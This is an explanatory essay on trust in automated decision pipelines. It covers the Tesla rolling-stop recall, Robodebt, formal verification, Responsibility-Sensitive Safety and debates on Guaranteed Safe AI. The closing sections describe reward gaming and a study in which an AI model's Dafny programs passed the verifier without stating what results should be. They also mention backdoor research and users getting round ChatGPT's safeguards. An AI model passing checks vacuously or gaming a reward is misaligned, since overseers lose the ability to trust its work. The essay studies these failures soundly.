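# Trust in automated decision pipelines: from human intent to program, input and output

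## The decision pipeline and where trust can fail

An automated decision pipeline is a chain of steps by which a computer carries out something a person wants, without asking that person again each time. Examples include the systems that compute government benefit payments, screen a bank's loan applications, move an aircraft's tail through its flight computer, or book a trip through an AI agent (a program that acts on instructions in plain language). A person wants a result, a program represents that intent, data go into the program, and a machine or an official acts on the output. The people who depend on the chain can rarely watch its inner steps, but they rely on them whether or not they have good reason to.

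*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, divides the pipeline into intent, program, input and output, and illustrates them with a self-driving car. The user's intent is for the car to stop at stop signs. The program looks for a stop sign in its input, the data from sensors such as video cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If it finds one, it outputs a STOP code. In the older robotics model of sensing, thinking and acting, the output comes at the end of thinking, and braking is the action that follows. Worn brake pads can therefore keep the car from stopping even when all four parts of the pipeline have worked.

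A person may distrust any link in this chain. The program may not express the intent, it may be running on different inputs than the person supposes, and the output may not come from that program and those inputs. Allen and colleagues' central question is how to make decision pipelines both useful and trustworthy. Usefulness is part of the question because safety alone is easy to achieve, for example by keeping a car in the garage so that it can't run a stop sign.

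The survey comes from people who build some of the tools it describes. Juels is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026), and Chainlink builds systems that bring outside data into programs. But the four-part frame doesn't depend on anyone's product, and the survey is sceptical of many claims from its own field.

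### Output = Program(Input)

Of all the links, the one between program and output is the easiest to state exactly:

Output = Program(Input)

Computational integrity means that the result that reaches the user is the one the stated program produces from the stated input. Allen and colleagues illustrate a breach with a chatbot. A user types that their shadow is the wrong colour and asks what the condition is called. The chatbot diagnoses a disease that can kill within two weeks, starts a countdown and demands a deposit of 0.24 ether, a cryptocurrency, for the cure. The user cannot tell from the text whether the model has malfunctioned or a thief has got into the system.

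A trusted computer, in the survey's usage, is a system that aims to guarantee computational integrity or to let others check it afterwards. It can attach a certificate to each output showing that the equation holds. In the shadow diagnosis example, a valid certificate would not improve the reply, but it would show the user that the model produced the text, so the fault lies in the model and not in interference with it.

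Data integrity, the matching property for the input, means that the data reached the program unaltered from their stated source. For example, if a program fetches the New York weather from a particular website, an oracle (a service that brings in outside data with evidence of their origin) can show that the report came from that site. But if the site reports rain on a dry day, the program still receives that false report unaltered. Allen and colleagues say that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data, which seems fair as long as the source has neither a fault nor a motive to mislead.

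### Four ways for one car to miss a stop sign

Suppose the car rolls through a junction where it should have stopped. A failure at any one of several points in the pipeline could have caused this, even if everything else worked correctly.

The program's rule might permit a rolling stop when no other traffic is near, as Tesla's driving software once did. The camera, computer and brakes all work. The program detects the sign, applies its rule and issues no STOP code, so Output = Program(Input) holds. But the owner wanted a full stop, which the rule does not require. To catch this failure, someone has to write down precisely what the car must do and check the program against that description.

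Or the rule is right, and a prankster has covered the stop sign with a board that shows a speed limit. The program searches the picture for a stop sign and correctly finds none. Computational integrity holds here, and so does data integrity, since the camera passed on exactly what stood in front of it. The tampering took place in the street, before there were any data to protect. A second source of information might have helped, for instance a map that records a stop sign at this junction. (With subtler doctoring, such as a few stickers that a human driver would ignore, one could just as well blame the program for misreading the sign. The links do not always come apart cleanly.)

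A swapped program is harder to notice. The car is running a different program from the one the manufacturer tested, perhaps because an update went wrong or an intruder installed it. The installed program may run flawlessly, and the equation fails only if "Program" means the version that the manufacturer tested. Any guarantee therefore has to identify the program precisely enough to exclude every other one, and the remedy for a swap is evidence of which program is actually running. This is a concern outside cars too. Allen and colleagues remark that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, a different one.

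Finally, the tested program may read a genuine picture and issue STOP, but the command may change on its way to the brakes. Electrical interference could alter it, or a device that somebody has clipped onto the car's wiring. The brake controller therefore needs a way to check that the message it receives is the one the program sent.

Whichever link breaks, the passenger sees only that the car does not stop and cannot tell which link is at fault. Repairing a different link does not solve the problem. For example, a proof that the tested program obeys the traffic rules does not help if the car runs a different program. Similarly, protecting the STOP message on its way to the brakes does not help if the rule never requires a stop.

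### "Computed correctly" and "correct"

The car computed the rolling stop correctly, but the output is still wrong. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers have long had terms for this problem. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure from what the system is for. This can happen because the system breaks its specification (the precise written statement of what it must do), or because it follows a specification that described its purpose badly. Verification checks for the first by comparing the program with the specification, and validation checks for the second by comparing the specification, or the finished system, with what people want.

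Avižienis and colleagues observe that people may recognise failures caused by a bad specification only afterwards, from the consequences, and may disagree about whether they are failures. A driver who likes rolling stops might deny that the car failed at all, and a certificate of computational integrity cannot settle that dispute.

The gap widens when the program is an AI model. In *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO* (2026), the University of Bern's announcement of the survey, Juels describes cryptography as a "hard" technology with rigorous properties and AI as a "soft" one that nobody fully understands. He says that joining them naively can be "like soldering Jell-O". A certificate might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a particular model examined a particular picture and reported no stop sign, but not whether the report was correct.

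### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is something a person has, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, quotes a definition of trust as the intention to "accept vulnerability" because one expects good behaviour from another. Avižienis and colleagues define it as "accepted dependence", and add that a person may accept dependence without thinking, or even unwillingly if there is no alternative. Someone claiming a public benefit, for example, cannot take the claim to another agency. They also suggest measuring trust by conduct. The larger the failures a person makes no provision for, the greater the trust. By that measure, a passenger who keeps a foot over the brake trusts the car less than one who falls asleep.

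People can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness justifies. According to *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), too much trust leads people to use a technology where it is unsafe, and too little leads them to leave a sound one unused. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted if a change in the system's trustworthiness would, at least in theory, change the trust. A passenger's confidence after two hundred uneventful rides in a self-driving car can fail this test. If the car's program contained a hidden instruction to ignore the stop sign at a junction the passenger has never visited, the rides would have gone the same way and the passenger would be just as confident. The passenger's confidence about that junction is therefore unwarranted, even if the car would in fact stop there.

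Experience of use, then, is not enough, and the definition in Schneider (2007), a draft chapter on computer security, reflects this. He calls a system trustworthy if it does everything its users expect and nothing they don't, despite component failures, attacks, operator errors and software flaws, and if there is a compelling basis for believing that it will. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* doesn't require that basis, and calls a system trustworthy if it can in fact keep to what people rely on it for. A car could meet this second definition without anyone being able to show that it does. Schneider's stricter definition is the practical one for a person deciding whether to get in, because that person has only evidence to go on. Kuipers similarly argues that robots must show they are worthy of trust before society accepts them.

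### Mistakes and attacks

Nearly every failure of the car could have happened with or without an attacker. For example, a sign can be hidden by snow or by a prankster. Avižienis and colleagues separate malicious faults from nonmalicious ones. They divide nonmalicious faults into mistakes, which people make unknowingly, and bad decisions, which people make deliberately without foreseeing the harm. Bad decisions often result from trade-offs with performance or cost. The rolling-stop rule is an example, since it presumably made the ride smoother. An attack is a malicious fault from outside the system, and it usually needs a vulnerability, which is an earlier fault inside the system that lets the attack do damage.

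A defence against accidents can give no protection against an attacker. Engineers can run the same computation on several identical units and compare the results. This works well if hardware faults are random and independent across units, but an intruder who can change the software on one unit can probably change it on all of them in the same way. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from a message and sends with it, reveals almost any accidental change, but an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match.

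### The trusted base

Every guarantee rests on assumptions. Suppose engineers prove that a program issues STOP whenever the camera picture contains a stop sign. The proof relies on the specification, including its account of what counts as a stop sign in a picture, and on the software that checked the proof. The proof is about the program's text, so the guarantee usually also relies on the compiler that translated the program into machine instructions and the processor that executes them. These make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but is not checked as part of it. The term broadens an older one from computer security, *trusted computing base (TCB)*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a TCB as the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy.

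A component belongs to the trusted base if its failure could void the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good grounds to think the component is sound. One way to strengthen a guarantee is to shrink the trusted base, for instance by proving the compiler correct as well. Another is to examine the remaining components more closely.

Comparing trusted bases is often more informative than comparing the guarantees themselves. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that can attest to the program running inside it. Anyone who relies on that attestation must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and Allen and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot rule out a backdoor. Users must also trust the data centre to keep attackers away from the machine, since current server designs gave up some resistance to physical attack for speed and scale. A succinct proof is a short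 cryptographic demonstration that a computation was correct. According to the survey, its security relies only on the hardness of certain mathematical problems, though the software that checks the proof must also be correct. This trusted base is still far smaller than a TEE's, but succinct proofs require a great deal of extra computation.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Much of the machinery for checking programs, inputs and outputs consists of three cryptographic tools.

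A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the file gives a hash that looks unrelated. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, "hello" gives a hash beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can identify an exact version of a program. An inspector who has the hash of the tested version can quickly check whether a given copy matches that version.

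A digital signature comes close to identifying who supplied a file, which a hash alone can't do. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a file, and anyone with the public key can check it. For example, a carmaker can sign each software update so that the car can refuse any update whose signature fails the check. Changing even one byte of a signed update makes the check fail. A valid signature shows only that somebody with the carmaker's private key signed the file. Someone who steals the key can sign updates too, and the carmaker can also sign a bad program.

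A commitment is a short published value that, like a sealed envelope, binds someone to a piece of data without revealing it. A hash of the data often works, but not if others could guess the data. If the secret were either STOP or GO, anyone could hash both words and compare the results with the published value. The usual solution is to hash the secret together with a long random number and disclose both later. Allen and colleagues describe a company that commits to the weights of its AI model, the numbers set during training, and then proves that each answer came from those weights while keeping them private. A carmaker could use a commitment more simply, by publishing one to its driving program in January. If investigators ask for the program after a crash in June, they can check that the company has given them the January version and not one it changed later. They would still have to find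 out whether the car was running that version and whether the program issued a command to stop.

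## Writing down what is wanted, and proving a program does it

"Stop at stop signs" is enough for a human driver, who already knows most of what the instruction leaves out. For a program, somebody has to decide and write down whether stopping means a speed of zero or just a crawl, where the car should stop if the road has no painted line, and what it should do if a police officer waves it on. These decisions make up the specification, which a programmer then turns into code.

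Each step from intent to specification to code loses something. A specification often leaves out the reason for the instruction. People want cars to stop so that drivers have time to look around and everyone can tell whose turn it is. If the specification contains only "speed zero before the line", the program has no basis for deciding what to do in a situation its authors didn't foresee. The code then replaces exact ideas with measurements. A wheel sensor can't establish that a speed is exactly zero, so the programmer might count any reading below 0.1 mph as a stop.

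Verification can expose a bad choice of threshold, but not a missing reason, because nobody wrote the reason down. Only validation can catch that.

### Tesla's rolling stop

On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to a small group of owners who were trying out "Full Self-Driving (Beta)", its driver-assistance system. The update introduced a function named "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop (a junction where every approach has a stop sign) at up to 5.6 mph, or 9 km/h. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, lists seven conditions for it:

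- The owner had enabled the function in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Nobody seems to have claimed that the software did otherwise, so checking the program against Tesla's specification would probably have found no fault. The filing gives an exact speed, but the code also needed a threshold for "sufficient" visibility and a test for which pedestrians were "relevant". A poor choice of either could have made the function dangerous even if the idea behind it was sound.

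Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. Another update, due in early February, would fix the defect by switching the function off. Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. A fault in a specification is present in every copy of the program, unlike a manufacturing fault in a part, which may affect only some of the cars that contain the part.

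According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" and that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and went on if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. NHTSA replied that federal law prohibits the sale of vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". Tesla's own letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, describes the function as a safety defect.

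Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from rolling stops, which gives Musk's view some support. But Claims Journal notes that only a few thousand cars had the beta software until the end of September 2021, so most of the fifteen months without a known crash involved a very small fleet. The regulator also had little measured evidence. Its filing system records only that entering the junction without a full stop "may increase the risk of collision".

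The disagreement is about whose intent the specification should express. Tesla wanted its cars to roll through stop signs, and presumably so did the owners, who had to opt in to a mode labelled "Assertive". State laws appeared to require a full stop. The owner's wishes might settle the matter if a stop affected only the person in the car, but a pedestrian at the junction also relies on the stop sign and had no part in choosing the setting. The law is a rough way of giving that pedestrian a say, and it is a better guide here than the preferences of the people who wrote or bought the software.

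### Robodebt

Tesla's program did what Tesla wanted. The Australian government wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits, but its program computed something else. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the system compared the fortnightly income people had reported with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

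A yearly figure and a fortnightly figure are not directly comparable, so the scheme used "income averaging", which spreads the year's income evenly over its 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing for the other 13. Averaging treats her yearly income of A$26,000 as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work.

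Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned. While jobless, she truthfully reports no income and receives the full A$600. If she had earned the averaged income of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only A$100. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$6,500 when she owes nothing. Averaging would be harmless if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year are especially unlikely to have done so.

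The fault in this example is in the rule, which treats a yearly total as evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The tax figure is genuine and the division is correct, so the example violates neither data integrity nor computational integrity.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that income averaging as the government used it did not produce accurate results. Her report describes a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

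The faults were also visible at the time. Amy Schneider (2023), in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a summary for community legal centres, writes that the scheme was known from its inception to be inconsistent with social security law. The New Daily (2023) reported evidence to the inquiry that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about its legality. So people had compared the rule with the law and found a conflict, but the government went ahead anyway. Better engineering would not have helped much, because validation is useful only if somebody who hears the objection has to act on it.

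Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. It collected less, wrongfully recovering more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled a class action in 2020. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the settlement consisted of more than A$720 million for debts the government had unlawfully claimed, A$400 million for unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation. The article also says the inquiry attributed at least three known suicides to the scheme.

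New evidence from the Royal Commission led the claimants to reopen the case, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The settlement was approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, Caulfield (2026) reported in August that the company that financed the case was appealing.

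### Proof and testing

Once people have settled on a specification, they can check whether the program meets it by testing or by formal verification. Testing means running the program on some inputs and looking at the results. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers.

A very small program shows how proof differs from testing. It receives a requested speed and a speed limit. If the request is no higher than the limit, it returns the request, and otherwise it returns the limit. The specification is that the result never exceeds the limit. The program returns the request only after checking that it is no higher than the limit. When it returns the limit, the result equals the limit. These two cases cover every possible pair of numbers, so the proof holds for all of them without anyone testing a pair. Proofs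 about real programs can run to many thousands of steps, so engineers use software to check them.

Rare disasters are especially hard to assess by testing alone. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), then engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, cite a rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of human driving in the United States. They assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. To test for one fatal accident in a billion hours, a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles at an average of 30 mph. The testing would have to start again after any change to the software that plans the car's driving.

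Even driving the required number of hours without a fatal accident is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A car with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident in each hour has about a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one. Simulation is quicker, but someone then has to show that the simulated drivers react to the car as real ones would, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think is as hard as validating the car itself.

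### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a proposed model that defines careful driving precisely enough for a proof. Its aim is for a car never to cause an accident. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it.

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. It has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, it must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another one. (None of these requires a full stop at an empty junction with a clear view. A car could obey all five and still roll through the stop sign.)

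The rule about hitting another car from behind becomes a formula for the gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may even be speeding up during that moment, before it brakes to a stop. The smallest safe gap d is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

The symbols mean:

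- v is the speed of the rear car, and u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards.
- B is the greatest braking of the front car.

The terms vρ and ½aρ² add up to the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The fraction with b is the distance that car then needs to stop, and the fraction with B is the distance the front car travels before it stops. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

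Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Before it responds, the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 m and reaches 16 m/s. It needs another 16²/8 = 32 m to stop. The front car stops in 15²/16, or about 14.06 m. The safe gap is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 m.

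If the specification assumes that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the car needs only 21.33 m to stop after it responds, and the safe gap shrinks to about 15.0 m. The proof is equally valid with this number. But if the car keeps a 15 m gap on a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it will hit the stationary car ahead at about 33 km/h. The braking figure is part of the trusted base because a person chose it.

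The formula gives the safe gap, and a second rule covers what the rear car must do when it loses that gap, for instance because the front car slows down. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is already standing still, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The cars start at a safe gap, and a collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room for the required response, so it either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again.

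*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a model of RSS written in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine program decisions with continuous motion, and a proof that cars obeying the model do not collide in the direction of travel. The project also translated the model into Python so that simulated cars could follow it. The translation preserves the safety proofs. When cars collide in a test of an unverified model, engineers can use the collision to correct the model.

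The theorem prover can't supply the right value of b or B. The driver behind can't know how hard the car in front can brake, and a car that runs into a fallen tree will stop faster than any brakes allow. A very large B covers more of these cases but requires a longer gap. If B is infinite, the rear car needs as much room as if the car ahead were already standing still. The gap in the example then grows from 25.7 m to 39.75 m, which is too long for traffic to flow normally.

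Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set these values. This seems right, since the values determine how risk and delay are divided among everyone on the road. The choice also depends partly on custom. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which studies how to express RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, says that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

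### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof far beyond following distances. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They do not think tests can provide such a guarantee, because testers may miss the dangerous cases. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

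The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification within the model. Ideally the guarantee is a proof, but it can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. RSS has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model is a pair of moving cars with assumed limits on response and braking, its specification is that the rear car doesn't hit the front one, and its guarantee is the inductive proof.

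Without a world model, engineers can prove only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that it issues STOP whenever the picture contains a stop sign. To prove that nobody gets hurt, they also need a world model that describes what happens on the road after the program issues STOP.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none at all, through simulators learned from data, to models that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers are ranked on an eleven-step scale, with ordinary tests near the bottom, and strong guarantees need one of the top three steps. The lowest of those three is a search through possible inputs with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered.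 A formal proof ranks higher, and it need not be readable, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it. This keeps the trusted base for the proof itself small, but people must still trust the world model and the specification as much as before.

For a self-driving car, they envisage a ranked rulebook as the specification and a world model that covers the weather, the road, other people and the car's own parts. Onboard monitors would check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of essential safety rules. In the following-distance example, a monitor might detect ice, and the system would then no longer assume braking of 6 m/s².

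Specifications are harder to write for systems with open-ended tasks. A developer might want a chatbot never to give harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well in normal use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems and hope that AI systems will help people draft and criticise specifications.

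They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification within the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

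The formula is sound, but a strong guarantee requires a very small ε, the model's chance of being wrong at each decision. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for an hour's drive is only about 96.5%. Guaranteeing the target of one failure in a billion hours would require an ε of about three in a hundred trillion. Somebody would have to justify that figure from observation, which brings back much of the difficulty with testing that the proof was meant to avoid.

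### How much of the world a proof can cover

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks the programme promises far more than it can deliver in the near term. He mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world is not one. For example, engineers on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. They did not prove anything about the landing itself, or even rule out a short circuit stopping the computer. According to one analysis he cites, programming faults account for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

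Dickson then turns to biology, because advocates of provable safety have suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, nobody could measure a body in enough detail to set up the simulation. Dickson expects AI to speed up the search for proofs, but he sees little evidence that it will soon solve the problems of modelling and measurement. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise says the necessary biology is "a thousand years" of progress away.

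One reader replied beneath Dickson's post that he had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is a machine that provably can't synthesise certain pathogens, which requires comparing sequences with known ones, not simulating a body. The reply is fair, but a machine that meets this easier specification by refusing every sequence on a list will still make a dangerous one that nobody has listed.

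Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson in the LessWrong discussion of the post. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but drew a different conclusion. He argued that nobody has to verify arbitrary software or machines, because engineers can design new ones that can be verified. RSS is some evidence for this. Its definitions were chosen so that a car can work out its response to each other car separately and then obey the strictest result. If RSS also required a car to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at once, and the simple proof would no longer work.

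Omohundro also disputed that science lacks complete rules for the physical world, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known physics fully describes everything in ordinary experience. Another participant objected that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. Instead, this participant said, they use approximations that suit one application, fit them to experiments, and allow generous margins for what the approximations miss. A third thought this understated how well the approximations are understood, since physicists usually know what they are leaving out and why. But Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells, so for safety these missing facts matter more than whether the fundamental laws are complete.

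Another objection in the same discussion does not depend on physics. A programmer can prove that code is free of a certain kind of memory error, or that it never runs two motors against each other, but it is much harder to prove that the code will do no damage elsewhere. For example, the code might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an undiscovered bug in a database on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe the database, including the bug, and every other system the code might reach.

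Omohundro responded by narrowing the goal. He mainly wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, for example with hardware that provably doesn't leak cryptographic keys. People can do such work now, but it is slow and expensive, and he expects AI to make it cheap. An untrusted AI system could supply the designs if it also supplied proofs that a trusted program could check. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another co-author, describes a small step in this direction, which he calls a toy example. He and his colleagues extracted the method that a trained network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

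Much of the disagreement disappears once the goal is narrowed like this. Dickson supports proofs about software and expects formal verification of approximate models to make cars and drones safer, but he rejects a guarantee that they will never crash. RSS fits his description well. It is an exact proof about a simplified road, and its value on a real road depends on how well people have chosen and checked a few numbers.

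Dickson also objects that, even with a perfect proof about a ten-line program, a buyer has to know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. To be certain, an inspector might have to take the machine apart and compare its circuits with the design, which someone using a chatbot over the internet can't do.

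## Programs learned from examples or written by AI models

A person can write a formula for a safe following distance, but nobody can write out a rule for detecting a stop sign in a picture. A camera picture is a grid of millions of numbers, and the numbers that make up a stop sign change with its distance, the light and the dirt on the paint. Engineers therefore have a computer find the rule from examples, which is called training. AI models now also write conventional code, and some developers accept it with little or no review. In both cases no person wrote the program, so it is harder to know whether it matches what people intended.

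### Training as a translation of intent

To train a stop-sign detector, a designer chooses a family of functions, a set of examples and a loss. The family is usually a neural network of fixed design, which computes a different function for each setting of its weights. The examples are pictures that people have labelled "sign" or "no sign". The loss is a formula that turns a function's mistakes into a single number:

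L(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here h is a function from the family, x₁ to xₙ are the pictures, y₁ to yₙ are their labels, and ℓ is the penalty for giving one answer when the label is another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to make L smaller, so the designer never picks the function itself.

The designer's intent reaches the program through these choices, sometimes through a single number. Suppose one detector misses 3 signs and raises 50 false alarms on the training pictures, while another misses 10 signs and raises 5 false alarms. If every mistake adds one penalty point, the totals are 53 and 15, and the second detector is better. If a missed sign adds 100 points instead, the totals are 350 and 1,005, and the first is better. The labels also affect what the detector learns. If the labellers mark every stop sign they can see, it will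 learn to report signs that face a side road and don't apply to the car.

### The crossing guard's sign

Suppose every stop sign in a set of 10,000 training pictures stands on a post. Detector A looks for a red octagon with the word STOP. Detector B looks for a red octagon on top of a post. Both answer correctly on all 10,000 pictures, so both have a loss of zero. Then a crossing guard holds up a stop sign by its short handle. Detector A reports a stop sign, but detector B does not.

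Nothing in the examples or the loss favours A. Which detector comes out of training depends on the family of functions and on details of the procedure, such as the random starting weights. Many functions can fit the same examples, even when the pictures are tiny. For example, there are 512 possible black-and-white pictures with three rows of three dots. If people label 100 of them, a function can still give either answer on each of the other 412, so 2⁴¹², or about 10¹²⁴, functions agree with every label. Training is useful because, in practice, the family and the procedure tend to favour functions that also work on new pictures of the same kind as the examples, but a picture of a crossing guard may not be of that kind.

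The usual check is to test the detector on pictures kept out of training. But if one picture in 20,000 shows a crossing guard, a test of 5,000 pictures has a 78% chance of containing none. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, make the same point about a bank that spot-checks a program for approving loans. Such a test measures accuracy well but misses wrong behaviour on rare inputs. Adding crossing guards to the training pictures would fix this case, but only if somebody thinks of it. A formal proof can't rule out these errors either, because it would need a precise definition of a stop sign in a picture, and the detector was trained from examples because nobody had one.

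### A good score with the purpose missed

Some programs learn from a score instead of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, a formula called the reward scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Suppose the designer of a driving program deducts one point for every second of delay and 10,000 points for a collision. A full stop at a quiet junction takes four seconds longer than a rolling one. If rolling through carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision, it loses one point on average, whereas stopping loses four. Training will therefore favour rolling stops, even if the designer never wanted them. The designer could add a penalty for passing a stop sign without stopping first, but a car could avoid that penalty by halting for an instant 50 metres before the line.

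A proof checker can accept a program without checking that its answers are right. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, attempted 164 short programming exercises ten times each in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the verifier had checked, for example, that they would finish running, but not that their answers were right. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs tied the proof to a condition in a separate specification. The other 3.4% stated some other condition, which may have been good enough.

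The score is more at fault here than the model. The instructions came from an earlier system, and their sample program didn't state such a condition either. The model also wasn't being trained to raise its acceptance rate, so the experiment doesn't show a model learning to exploit a reward. It does show how easily a model could exploit the score. A model rewarded only for acceptance would gain nothing by stating a demanding condition, and it would risk failing to prove it.

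### Backdoors

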